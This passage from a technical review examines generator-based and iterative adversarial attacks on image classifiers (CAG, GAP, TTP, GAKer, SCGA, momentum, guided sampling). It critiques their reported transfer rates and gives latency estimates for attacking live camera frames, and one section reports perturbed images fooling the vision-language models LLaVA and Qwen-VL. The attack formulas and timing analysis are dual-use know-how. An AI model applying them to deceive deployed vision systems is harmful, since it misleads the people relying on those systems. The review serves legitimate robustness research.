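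We can only guess at a fairer speed-up. If both attacks ran in batches and an iteration took two to three times as long as CAG's pass, 50 iterations would take 100 to 150 times as long as CAG. The speed-up could be smaller still, because the 1.44 seconds may not include computing the class activation maps. If they don't, and computing a map takes as long as the U-Net's pass, CAG's time would double, but it would still be 50 to 75 times as fast per image.

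Phan and colleagues conclude that CAG is practical for real-time use, but they measured only its throughput, about 6,900 images per second, and not its latency for a single image.

The measured time also excludes training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 500 epochs require about 25 million gradients from the classifier. With the same number of gradients, projected gradient descent could attack 500,000 images at the full 50 iterations each, fifty times the number in the test.

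### Transfer from one CIFAR-10 classifier

For the black-box test, Phan and colleagues computed or trained every attack on ResNet-18 and tried the perturbed images on five other classifiers from the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families. The number in a model's name is its number of layers. All the attacks were targeted.

| Attack | ResNet-34 | VGG-11 | VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-169 | Average as printed |
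|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative fast gradient sign method | 30.5% | 21.4% | 23.9% | 29.0% | 28.7% | 26.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 45.4% | 28.5% | 34.9% | 41.2% | 40.1% | 38.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 7.6% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 6.6% | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| CAG, no dropout | 86.5% | 66.5% | 94.1% | 83.6% | 85.7% | 83.8% |
| CAG, dropout 0.3 | 91.8% | 77.8% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 91.3% | 89.2% |

The average given for CAG without dropout is slightly wrong, since the five results average 83.3%. Dropout therefore added about six points. The average rose at every dropout level tested, to 85.9% at p = 0.1 and 87.9% at p = 0.2. VGG-11, the hardest victim model for CAG, gained eleven points, while VGG-13 gained less than one.

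CAG already led projected gradient descent by about 45 points without dropout, so dropout explains little of the lead, and something else in the generator or its training must matter more. *Any Target Can be Offense*, a 2024 paper on a later generator, says that generators generalise better because they learn the general appearance of the target class instead of one classifier's decision boundary. The CAG experiments do not test that explanation.

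The baselines, however, were weak. None of the three iterative attacks included a step meant to improve transfer, although the older version of Foolbox already offered the momentum attack, which does so by carrying part of each gradient over into the next step. If the attacks stopped as soon as ResNet-18 predicted the target class, that would have weakened them further, as it would have in Suya and colleagues' experiments. Foolbox encourages early stopping because Rauber and colleagues designed it to find the smallest perturbation that works, which is useful for measuring a model's robustness but is a poor way to attack a different model.

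Carlini-Wagner's 7.9% is the least informative result in the table because its perturbations had a norm of only 0.009, less than a tenth of CAG's. The attack minimises perturbation size, so it stops when the target class is barely ahead on ResNet-18. A small difference between ResNet-18 and another classifier is then enough to undo the attack.

The gap between the other two baselines is also suspicious. Phan and colleagues describe the iterative fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as equivalent under an L∞ budget. They gave both the same budget, step size and iteration limit, and the average norms were equal, yet one transferred 26.7% of the time and the other 38.0%. Some unreported setting made an eleven-point difference, nearly twice the effect of dropout, and other settings could have raised both baselines further.

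Later work on iterative attacks weakens the case that the 45-point lead reflects a general advantage of generators. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Zhao, Liu and Larson that targeted attacks need significantly more iterations to converge than untargeted ones, and that replacing the cross-entropy loss with one on the model's raw scores improves transfer. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) compared two generators newer than CAG with an iterative attack that uses this loss and adds a fine-tuning stage. Against DenseNet-121, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the iterative attack matched one of the generators at a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. At a budget of 8, the iterative attack succeeded 44.8% of the time, compared with 38.6% for that generator.

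### Transfer on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment has a better baseline. Phan and colleagues compared CAG with two versions of GAP, one with its original architecture and one with the same U-Net as CAG. They trained all the generators on ResNet-18, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121 together because CAG took a long time to converge with a single classifier. Training on several classifiers also reduced overfitting, so they lowered CAG's dropout to 0.1.

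Since each GAP generator handles only one target class, the comparison used five random classes: black swan, Tibetan terrier, tiger beetle, cliff dwelling and hook. Each entry below is an average over three classifiers and 10,000 images.

| Generator | Target classes | Training models | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP, original architecture | 5 | 92.0% | 80.3% |
| GAP, same U-Net as CAG | 5 | 98.1% | 85.7% |
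| CAG | 5 | 97.7% | 94.6% |
| CAG | 1,000 | 97.1% | 93.4% |

With the U-Net, GAP was slightly ahead of CAG on the training models but nine points behind on unseen ones, apparently because it had fit the three training classifiers more closely. The architecture was the same, so the gap must come from something else, possibly the dropout, the map term or the training on many target classes at once. The experiment doesn't separate these. If training on many classes is the cause, sharing one network among all classes improves transfer as well as saving storage.

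CAG did only 1.2 points worse when the attacks were spread over all 1,000 classes than when they targeted just five. Those five were therefore not unusually easy for it, and a single network with 30 MB of weights could target all 1,000 almost as well.

But the unseen models, ResNet-34, VGG-13 and DenseNet-169, were deeper versions of the same three designs used in training. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already tested pairs of models from these three families and found much higher transfer success rates between similar architectures. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), untargeted perturbations from an iterative attack transferred close to 100% of the time between different depths of one family, and sometimes far less often to other families. The 94.6% result is therefore evidence that CAG transfers to deeper versions of known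 designs, but little evidence that it transfers to unfamiliar ones.

GAP was tested on the same victim models, so the nine-point difference between the generators is still valid, at least for related models. Most of this criticism also doesn't apply to the CIFAR-10 experiment, where CAG was trained only on a ResNet and four of the five victim models belonged to other families. With dropout 0.3, its average on those four was 88.6%, barely lower than on all five. The experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for 1,000 classes and larger photographs. None of the six classifiers in the paper was a transformer, a design that has since become common in image recognition.

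### Later generators for many classes

Gu and colleagues list CAG among several generators conditioned on the target class. Another, MAN (2019), adds the class to the network's intermediate features instead of its input. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) introduced C-GSP, which divides the classes into subsets and trains one generator for each. It therefore needs more networks than CAG, which uses one for all 1,000 classes.

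According to *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a generator conditioned on class labels supports only a limited number of classes, and existing multi-target attacks overfit to the classes they were trained on. CAG's 93.4% over 1,000 classes is hard to reconcile with the first finding. A generous perturbation budget and closely related victim models could both have made the task easier, but the norm isn't defined clearly enough to tell how much. The overfitting does apply to CAG, because its embedding layer has no useful plane for a class that was absent from training.

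Liu and colleagues object that current methods all encode the target label as a one-dimensional list of numbers, which loses the spatial detail an image needs. CAG is an exception because it uses a full-size plane for every class, which it learns from random numbers during training. Liu and colleagues instead use Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator that already has information about what the class looks like, to compute a stack of four 64 × 64 planes from the class's name.

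## Training image generators whose perturbations transfer

An iterative attack on a 224 × 224 photograph can adjust 150,528 colour values to exploit any quirk in how the surrogate model processes that image. A one-pass generator uses the same weights for all images, so it can lower its training loss only by finding patterns that work on tens of thousands of photographs. Such patterns are more likely to reflect general features of the classes that other models have also learned.

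The weakness of this argument is that the gradients still come from the surrogate. Varied photographs stop the generator from fitting a single image, but it can still overfit the surrogate model. Training will tend to find any flaw that the surrogate shows on every photograph, even if no other model shares it. This overfitting can be severe. When Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained GAP generators on VGG-19 in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, the attack success rate was 98.2% on VGG-19 but only 5.9% on ResNet-152.

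### GAP and the output label

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, which appeared at a conference in 2018, trained GAP to change the surrogate's output label. As CAG later did, GAP scales the generator's output to the budget, adds it to the photograph and clips the result before the surrogate classifies it. Let q be the probability the surrogate gives to a class and H = −ln q the cross-entropy for that class. The two losses are

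untargeted: −ln H, with q for the true class

targeted: ln H, with q for the target class

Poursaeed and colleagues say only that these losses worked well, but in the untargeted attack the extra logarithm shifts training toward images that don't yet fool the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate gives the true class a probability q of 99%. The derivative of plain cross-entropy with respect to that class's raw score has size 1 − q = 0.01, so the images that need the most work hardly influence training. With the logarithm, the size is (1 − q)/(−ln q), or 0.995. Once the image fools the surrogate and q has dropped to 1%, the size is 0.99 for the plain loss and only 0.21 for the logarithmic one.

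In the targeted attack, the same formula keeps pushing the generator toward the target class after the surrogate predicts that class. This might help transfer, since Carlini-Wagner's perturbations, which fool the surrogate by only a small margin, transferred poorly in the CAG experiments.

Poursaeed and colleagues tested transfer only for universal perturbations, and the results depended heavily on the pair of models. A pattern trained on VGG-16 changed the label of 89.6% of images on VGG-19 and 52.2% on ResNet-152, while a pattern trained on ResNet-152 changed only about 31% on either VGG model. Training on both VGG models raised the result on ResNet-152 to 54.1%. The researchers present this as evidence that training on more models helps, but the gain over VGG-16 alone is only 1.9 points.

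### GAP's running times

The GAP paper's appendix gives average times per image, with a batch size of one and the generator split across two GPUs. These times are meant to be latencies, unlike the throughput figures for CAG and GE-AdvGAN.

| Victim model's task | Generator | Titan X or Xp | Tesla K40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, untargeted | ResNet, 6 blocks, 50 filters | 0.27 ms | 4.7 ms |
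| Classification, targeted | ResNet, 6 blocks, 57 filters | 0.28 ms | 4.8 ms |
| Segmentation, targeted | U-Net, 8 layers, 200 filters | 132.8 ms | 511.7 ms |
| Segmentation, targeted | ResNet, 9 blocks, 145 filters | 335.7 ms | 2,396.9 ms |

The segmentation models label every pixel of a 1024 × 512 street scene. Neither of the generators for attacking these models could keep up with a camera running at 25 frames per second, which allows 40 milliseconds per frame.

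The classification times look too short. The larger ResNet generator handles about 5.9 times as many pixels as an image at Inception-v3's usual size of 299 × 299. It also has 2.5 times as many filters as the smaller generator, which multiplies the work by about 6.5, and 1.5 times as many blocks. The larger generator therefore does at most 57 times the arithmetic, yet it took 1,200 times as long on the faster card. Dividing its 335.7 milliseconds by 57 gives about 6 milliseconds for the smaller generator, much longer than the reported 0.28 milliseconds.

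A program can hand work to a GPU and continue before the GPU has finished, so the timer may have stopped too early, though we can't confirm this from the paper. At 6 milliseconds, the faster card would still keep up with a live camera, but the same calculation gives 42 milliseconds for the Tesla K40, which is slightly too slow.

### Looking beyond the label

In 2019, Naseer et al. changed GAP's loss to a relativistic cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the surrogate's scores for the perturbed image, while the relativistic version uses the difference between those scores and the scores for the original. Suppose an untargeted attack lowers the true class's score from 12 to 7 in one photograph and from 8 to 7 in another, and the other classes' scores are the same in both photographs and don't change. Ordinary cross-entropy is then equal for the two perturbed images, but the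 relativistic loss differs because the true class's score fell by five in the first and by one in the second.

The method, usually called CDA, was meant for cross-domain attacks, in which the generator trains on one kind of image, such as paintings, and the victim model works with another.

Two years later, Naseer and colleagues argued that both losses share a flaw. They push images across the surrogate's class boundaries, and those boundaries differ between models. Their generator, TTP (Transferable Targeted Perturbations), instead tries to make the surrogate respond to a perturbed photograph as it responds to real photographs of the target class. The main term of the loss is

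L = KL(P′‖Q) + KL(Q‖P′), with KL(P‖Q) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

P′ is the surrogate's output for a perturbed image, converted to probabilities, and Q is the surrogate's output for a real image of the target class. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when P′ and Q match.

Suppose the surrogate assigns real fire engines probabilities of 70% for fire engine, 20% for tow truck and 10% for everything else. A perturbed cat image that scores 98%, 1% and 1% nearly minimizes GAP's loss, with a cross-entropy of 0.02. TTP's loss is still 0.87, because the surrogate assigns the image a much lower tow-truck probability than it assigns real fire engines.

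TTP adds two more terms with equal weight. One applies the same loss to rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the training photographs, so that the generator learns patterns that survive such changes. The other measures how closely the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images in a batch resemble its outputs for their altered copies, and trains the generator to match the similarities among real images of the target class. TTP also blurs the generator's output slightly, which removes fine detail, before clipping it to the budget.

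Naseer and colleagues trained all three kinds of generator for ten target classes and tested each class on 49,950 ImageNet photographs, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The averages below are taken over four unseen victim models for each surrogate.

| Surrogate | Success on the surrogate, all three | GAP, unseen models | CDA, unseen models | TTP, unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98–99% | 11.4% | 11.6% | 37.9% |
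| DenseNet-121 | 97–98% | 40.2% | 46.8% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 96–97% | 64.2% | 69.4% | 79.7% |

The three methods perform almost equally on the surrogate itself, so white-box results can't be used to tell which one transfers best. The relativistic loss added five to seven points with two of the surrogates and nothing with VGG-19. TTP did better than the relativistic loss with all three, but the surrogate mattered more than the loss, since GAP trained on ResNet-50 did better than TTP trained on DenseNet-121.

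A larger test, with 100 classes instead of ten, produced the same ranking. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TTP averaged 74.3% on the same four victim models, compared with 55.7% for CDA and 52.6% for GAP.

Part of TTP's lead comes from the altered copies, which GAP and CDA did not use. On VGG-16, they raised TTP's average success rate from 63.5% to 78.8%, but the rate rose from 43.9% to 94.9% for hippopotamus and by only 0.2 points for grey owl. Another test attacked a VGG-16 trained on images with altered textures, which makes a model rely more on shape. TTP with only its main loss term, and no altered copies, succeeded more than twice as often as GAP or CDA in this test. So the new loss also contributes, at least against this difficult victim, but the experiments did not test GAP with the same altered copies.

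When the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the "features" that TTP matches are its 1,000 class scores, so the generator still learns from information about the classes. This qualifies the claim that TTP doesn't depend on class boundaries. A better test of that claim used MoCo, a network trained without labels, as the surrogate. TTP still transferred better than GAP and CDA, which learned from a classifier trained with labels. The choice of training images also mattered little, since generators trained on paintings averaged only one to two points less on unseen models than those trained on ImageNet photographs.

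Using several surrogates reduces overfitting more directly. With four VGG models in place of VGG-19 alone, TTP's average on the same unseen models rose from 37.9% to 60.5%, and with four DenseNets in place of one it rose from 60.4% to 82.8%. This may be because a generator trained against several models can't rely on one model's cues alone. In the unrestricted patterns for snowmobile, the generator trained on DenseNet-121 drew mostly the blades, while the one trained on DenseNet-169 emphasised pine trees in the background.

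### One class, many classes or any class

TTP and GAP need a new generator for every target class, and even CAG cannot target a class missing from its training data. *Any Target Can be Offense* introduced GAKer, a generator that takes an image of the target object as input instead of a class label.

A frozen copy of the surrogate, without its final classification layer, turns that picture into a list of features. Small additional layers adapt this list and insert it into every block of a U-Net, which meanwhile processes the photograph under attack. The authors call this latent infection. With F for the feature extractor, x for the photograph, x′ for its perturbed version and z for the picture of the target object, the loss is

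Loss = D(F(x′), F(z)) + 0.5 · D(F(x′ − x), F(z))

where D is one minus the cosine similarity. The first part makes the perturbed photograph resemble the target object in the surrogate's features. The second demands the same of the perturbation by itself. No class label appears in the loss, so in principle any picture can serve as the target.

GAKer was trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with 325 images per class, and then tested on the other 800. The comparison with TTP used ten of the 200 training classes and ten separate TTP generators. The figures below are averages over seven victim models, including three transformer-based ones and excluding the surrogate.

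| Surrogate | TTP, ten classes | GAKer, the same ten classes | GAKer, 800 unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.9% | 60.7% | 12.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 60.1% | 54.6% | 12.5% |
| VGG-19 | 28.2% | 15.8% | 5.5% |

Covering 200 classes with one generator does not consistently reduce attack success. GAKer scored eight points higher than the specialised generators with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but lower with the other two surrogates. Unseen classes are much harder. C-GSP, the earlier many-class generator, never exceeded 0.15% on them, so GAKer's results are new, but they are still low against dissimilar models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, GAKer reached 26.0% on VGG-19 and 1.4% on a vision transformer. The paper's text reports 41.69% for VGG-19, but its table lists that figure as the white-box result on ResNet-50.

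The comparison between seen and unseen classes is slightly unfair to the unseen ones. For each training class, the attack used the picture that the surrogate classified most confidently, while for each unseen class it used one drawn at random from ten clear pictures. The unseen classes were also new only to the generator, because the feature extractor came from a classifier trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. These results therefore don't show how well GAKer would work with an object that the surrogate hadn't been trained on.

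Generators trained on 10 or 50 classes did poorly on unseen classes. Training on 500 classes instead of 200 raised the white-box success rate on unseen classes to 49.45%, but the authors considered the gain too small to justify the extra training.

GAKer appeared to do much better against LLaVA and Qwen-VL, two vision-language models that answer questions about images. When asked whether a picture contained the target object from an unseen class, they wrongly answered yes for 56% and 53% of the perturbed images, compared with 7% and 8% of unaltered ones. But a yes-or-no question is easier to get wrong than a choice among 1,000 classes. LLaVA answered that the original object was absent in only 23% of cases, so it must have answered that both objects were present in about a third of the images. These 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest.

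### A loss inside the generator

All these methods evaluate a perturbation by its effect on the surrogate. *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCGA, which adds a loss on the generator's own intermediate layers. SCGA is added to existing generators for untargeted attacks.

Most of their analysis uses BIA, a generator from 2022 that needs no labels. BIA minimises

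L_adv = cos(F_k(x), F_k(x′))

where F_k(x) is the output of the surrogate's k-th layer for the original photograph and F_k(x′) is the output for the perturbed one. The loss falls as the two sets of features point in increasingly different directions.

BIA's generator shrinks the photograph, passes it through six residual blocks and enlarges it again. Jeong and colleagues noticed that the object's outline fades as it passes through the blocks. They divided each block's features into foreground and background and measured how well the foreground matched the real object, using intersection over union (the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together). It fell from 36.2% in the early blocks to 30.2% in the late ones. They reasoned that if the generator loses the object's shape, it will spread the perturbation over regions that influence other models less.

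SCGA therefore trains two copies of the generator, a student and a teacher. The student learns by gradient descent. After each step, the teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

θ′ ← ηθ′ + (1 − η)θ

If η is 0.99, for instance, the teacher moves 1% of the way. Its weights are thus a running average of the student's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Both copies process the same unaltered photograph, and a second loss compares their features in the early blocks:

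L_cons = Σ_ℓ W_ℓ · max(0, τ − cos(s_ℓ, t_ℓ))

Here s_ℓ and t_ℓ are the student's and teacher's features in block ℓ, W_ℓ is a learned weight, and τ is a threshold. If τ were 0.9, a similarity of 0.7 would add a penalty of 0.2 times the weight, and a similarity of 0.95 would add none. The student's features can therefore differ a little from the teacher's, but they can't abruptly lose the object's outline. The full loss is L_adv + λ·L_cons, where λ sets the strength of the second term.

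The attack uses only the teacher, which has the same architecture as the original generator. It still takes one forward pass, so SCGA adds no computing time per image. It does add work in training, where each step also needs a pass through the teacher's early layers.

### Where the semantic loss helps

Jeong and colleagues added SCGA to six generators and measured the change in three settings:

- 21 unseen ImageNet classifiers, including transformers and newer designs such as Mamba
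- classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft, which the generator had no images from
- models for other tasks, two for segmentation and two for detecting objects

All changes below are in percentage points. A stronger attack raises the attack success rate and lowers the other three scores.

| Generator | Unseen classifiers, attack success rate | Unseen domains, accuracy | Segmentation score | Detection score |
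|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA (2019) | +8.55 | −15.12 | −0.18 | −0.71 |
| LTP (2021) | +8.47 | −9.15 | −0.86 | −1.39 |
| BIA (2022) | +1.47 | −3.96 | −1.35 | −0.20 |
| GAMA (2022) | +1.44 | −2.47 | −1.01 | −0.16 |
| FACL (2024) | +1.35 | −2.27 | −0.88 | −0.46 |
| PDCL (2024) | +0.09 | −0.85 | −1.04 | −0.73 |

The older generators gained the most from SCGA. PDCL gained almost nothing across models, and its success rate fell on ten of the 21. Jeong and colleagues suggest that PDCL's training, which uses the image-and-text model CLIP, may override the finer structure that SCGA preserves. Another possible explanation is that SCGA provides something newer generators already get by other means.

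An average can hide large differences between victim models. CDA's success rate rose by 7 to 42 points on eleven classifiers but changed by about a point or less on the other ten, including the Mamba models. LTP improved on all 21. Transfer is also uneven for other kinds of victim. A one-pass attack published in 2026, which targets detectors of synthetic images, worked much less consistently on detectors it had not been trained against.

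In the unseen domains, the victim models were 90.9% accurate on unaltered images. BIA lowered this to 51.1%, and adding SCGA lowered it further to 47.1%. SCGA made less difference across tasks. BIA alone cut the average segmentation score from 74.1 to 24.8, and SCGA removed only another 1.35 points. SCGA's gains were larger when BIA used a U-Net generator, at 3.36 points for segmentation and 1.83 for detection, partly because that version of BIA was weaker without SCGA.

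Jeong and colleagues also counted the images that an attack accidentally corrects. For example, a perturbation might change a victim model's prediction for a cormorant from albatross to cormorant. An attack success rate based on correctly classified images excludes these cases. Across the unseen classifiers, BIA corrected 8.53% of the images that the victims had misclassified, and SCGA lowered this rate only to 8.32%.

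### Whether the outline explains the gains

SCGA improves most of the generators, but the evidence is mixed on whether it does so by making their outlines steadier, as the paper proposes. If it does, the generators whose outlines became steadier should have gained the most. The paper measures steadiness by how much the foreground match varies between blocks. PDCL had the largest drop in variation of the six generators, from 2.08 to 0.71, but its transfer to unseen classifiers hardly changed. For LTP, the variation rose from 2.59 to 2.98, yet the success rate improved by 8.47 points.

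Jeong and colleagues' analysis of coarse and fine detail in the generator's features has a similar problem, because their explanation fits both a rise and a fall in coarse detail and is therefore hard to test. SCGA increased the share of coarse detail for most generators, which they take as a sign that the object's structure survives. In LTP's late blocks, the share fell from 95% to 75%, which they interpret as a useful return of fine detail.

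In SCGA's ablation tests, plain BIA had an average success rate of 42.55% on unseen classifiers. Adding the averaged teacher without the consistency loss lowered it to 33.37%, while adding both raised it to 44.02%. The paper describes each component as an improvement, which is true for unseen domains but not for unseen classifiers. The consistency loss seems to reverse the drop caused by averaging and add about 1.5 points over plain BIA.

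The loss helped only when applied to the early blocks, as the outline theory predicts. Applying it to the middle blocks, the late blocks or all blocks gave 41.7% to 41.9%, slightly worse than plain BIA. For segmentation, however, the late blocks worked best.

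## Iterative image attacks: spending computation to gain transfer

An iterative attack needs no trained generator, so it can start on any photograph with any target class. But it needs gradients from the surrogate for every image, and simply repeating the gradient-sign step makes transfer worse. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, reports this effect. Replacing one large step with ten small ones raised the success rate on the surrogate, ResNet-50, from 49.2% to 99.6%. The average success rate on seven other classifiers fell from 28.5% to 19.6%, presumably because the extra steps fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50.

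Momentum and random input transformations improve transfer without extra passes through the surrogate. Sampling several gradients per step or attacking several surrogates at once can improve it further, but both multiply the number of passes.

### Momentum and input diversity

Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients and moves each pixel in the direction of that sum. Input diversity randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size before the surrogate classifies it. With both, the update is

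Gₖ = ∇ₓL(T(xₖ), y)

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + Gₖ / ‖Gₖ‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁))

T is the random transformation, which changes at every step. The running sum g starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values) gives all steps equal weight.

Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is 3, then 2, then −1. Without momentum, the pixel moves up twice and then down. With μ = 1, the running sums are 3, 5 and 4, so the single negative gradient doesn't reverse the direction and the pixel moves up all three times.

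Input diversity counters a different kind of overfitting. A surrogate may respond to some pattern only at one size and position, and an attack gains little from such a pattern when both keep changing.

Both additions need only the usual forward and backward pass per step. For a 224 × 224 photograph, momentum stores 150,528 extra numbers, about 0.6 MB. The table shows results from Wang and colleagues' benchmark for untargeted attacks with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The last column averages results across the seven unseen classifiers without defences.

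| Attack | Passes per image | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Unseen classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 2 | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| Ten steps | 20 | 99.6% | 19.6% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 20 | 99.9% | 34.3% |
| Ten steps with momentum and input diversity | 20 | 98.7% | 50.9% |

The success rate on unseen classifiers thus rose from 19.6% to 50.9% for the same 20 passes.

Transformations are even more important in targeted attacks. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, found that loss functions designed for targeted transfer largely fail without transformations. Of the 12 basic transformations they studied, simple scaling helped most. They argue that scaling works because most vision models learn from randomly rescaled photographs and so share a tolerance for changes of scale, which an attack can exploit.

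Their attack, S4ST, combines scaling with other transformations and applies some of the scaling to separate blocks of the image. They chose and tuned these transformations using stand-ins for an unknown victim, each made by placing a different transformation in front of the surrogate. They argue that earlier methods often relied on feedback from the supposedly unknown victim models, which would make the published success rates too optimistic.

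### Sampling several gradients per step

A perturbation may fool the surrogate because it sits on a narrow peak of the loss. Another model's peaks are in slightly different places, so the same perturbation may fail there. A perturbation on a broad plateau, where the loss stays high in every direction, is more likely to transfer. Many attacks search for such a plateau by computing gradients at several points around the current image.

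Variance tuning corrects the current gradient with the average gradient at random nearby points. With 20 points, each step needs 21 gradients, so ten steps take 420 forward and backward passes. In the benchmark, variance tuning with momentum reached 54.6% on the unseen classifiers, less than four percentage points above input diversity, which took 20 passes. Later attacks gain much more from nearby points, with PGN reaching 75.7% and MEF 86.7%.

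Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, changed how the attack chooses these points. In their method, point i is

x̂ᵢ = xₖ + |p| · sign(Gᵢ₋₁)

where Gᵢ₋₁ is the gradient at the previous point and p is random, with values up to twice the perturbation budget. The last gradient sets the direction and chance sets the distance. The attack adds up the gradients from 20 such points and feeds the sum into the momentum rule. Ten steps therefore need 200 gradients, or 400 passes.

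With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, replacing 20 random points per step with 20 guided points raised the average untargeted success rate on eight unseen models from 63.7% to 79.9% without adding passes. Adding input diversity to guided sampling raised the average over all nine models, including the surrogate, from 82.1% to 90.1%, again without more passes.

By contrast, RAP, an older attack that also searches for flat regions, ran 400 steps, each with up to eight inner steps. It averaged only 46.1% on the eight unseen models.

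Guided sampling is slower on live input than its number of passes suggests. A GPU can process all 20 random points at once because they are independent, but it must process guided points one after another because each depends on the previous gradient. This matters little for a large batch of stored photographs, which keeps the GPU busy anyway, but a single camera frame requires 200 gradients in sequence.

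Ten steps are also too few for targeted attacks. Guided sampling had the best targeted result of the nine attacks Niu and colleagues compared on ResNet-50, but its success rate averaged only 8.5% on the unseen models. Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted attacks.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

An ensemble attack averages the losses, raw scores or probabilities of several surrogates and follows the gradient of the result. Each additional surrogate adds a forward and a backward pass to every step.

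The benchmark includes a good test of whether an ensemble helps against unfamiliar designs, because the surrogates were four convolutional networks and four of the unseen victim models were based on transformers. On those four victims, the momentum attack averaged 22.8% with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, while the plain ensemble averaged 54.4%.

More elaborate ensembles may not improve much on simpler ones. Wang and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that methods which adjust the surrogates' weights or regularise their gradients outperform plain averaging. Of the four methods they cite, three had a lower overall average than the plain ensemble's 66.8%, and the fourth was only 0.3 points higher. MBA, which fine-tunes a surrogate in order to sample many variants of it, did better at 74.1%.

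Niu and colleagues' results let us compare adding samples with adding surrogates. The ensemble in this table consists of ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and the vision transformer ViT-B. The averages cover the six victim models unseen in both settings.

| Attack | Surrogates | Gradients per image | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1 | 10 | 28.8% |
| Momentum | 3 | 30 | 52.9% |
| Guided sampling | 1 | 200 | 81.6% |
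| Guided sampling | 3 | 600 | 94.2% |

Adding two more surrogates to the momentum attack gained 24 points and required three times as many gradients, while guided sampling gained 53 points and required 20 times as many. However, the ensemble's gain may be partly due to architectural similarity, because one of the added surrogates and four of the six victims have Inception designs.

The two attacks also differed greatly in their effect on five commercial models that accept images, all since superseded. The models classified 79.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly. The momentum attack with the three surrogates lowered accuracy to 74.7%, while guided sampling lowered it to 47.5%.

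### Measured speed and memory

A ten-step attack with momentum is fast when a GPU processes many images together. Niu and colleagues measured 43.5 images per second on ResNet-50 (using 8.37 GB of memory), 52.6 on Inception-v3 (5.96 GB) and 27.0 on ViT-B (5.47 GB).

ViT-B needed more memory per image than ResNet-50, about 171 MB compared with 131 MB. Its total was the lowest because its batches held 32 images and the others held 64. Batch sizes also differed between attacks, with 16 for RAP and one for ANDA, so the frame rates in this comparison weren't measured on equal terms.

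At 43.5 images per second, the momentum attack could process a camera's 25 frames per second on average, but the experiment didn't measure the latency for a single frame.

Sampling makes the attack much slower. With 40 samples per step, guided sampling processed 2.5 images per second and PGN 1.3. PGN approximates second derivatives from differences between gradients, which probably explains why it took about twice as long.

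Guided sampling thus computed 400 gradients in 0.4 seconds, or about one per millisecond. If time is proportional to the number of samples, the standard 20 samples would take about 0.2 seconds per image, which is five times the interval between camera frames even with batching.

### A smaller surrogate

An attacker can also reduce the computation needed for each gradient. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) used knowledge distillation to train a small student model, a ResNet-18, to reproduce the outputs of two larger teachers, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161. One version switched between the teachers every four epochs, and another used both at once.

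They then ran ten steps of projected gradient descent on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested the perturbations on GoogLeNet, an unseen classifier.

| Surrogate | Time for 10,000 images | Success on GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.6 s | 93% |
| DenseNet | 139.6 s | 91% |
| Both teachers together | 201.2 s | 96% |
| Student, alternating teachers | 33.0 s | 95% |
| Student, both teachers at once | 32.0 s | 93% |

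The ensemble took almost as long as its two members combined, as expected from the number of passes. The student with alternating teachers was about six times as fast as the ensemble, and its success rate was only one percentage point lower. But ResNet-50 alone was already almost three times as fast as the ensemble, with a success rate of 93%.

The experiment doesn't show that distillation caused the good transfer, because it didn't include a ResNet-18 trained in the usual way for comparison. Such a model would be just as fast and might transfer about as well. Pradhan and colleagues also reported the students that did best against GoogLeNet. Across all their training settings, the ten-step success rate ranged from 83% to 95%, and an attacker without access to the victim couldn't have known which student to choose.

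The task was also fairly easy. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 25 on the 0-to-255 scale, more than an L∞ budget of 16 permits. At that size, a single gradient-sign step on the alternating student succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the ensemble.

Training the student takes time up front, as training a generator does. Attacking each image then takes about 17 milliseconds less than with the ensemble. If training took an hour, the attacker would have to perturb about 214,000 images to recover the time.

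### Preparing a start before the input arrives

Even with a fast surrogate, a live deadline may leave time for only a few steps, so the attack's starting point matters a great deal. For example, if each forward or backward pass takes five milliseconds, an attack that has 40 milliseconds per frame can take four gradient steps.

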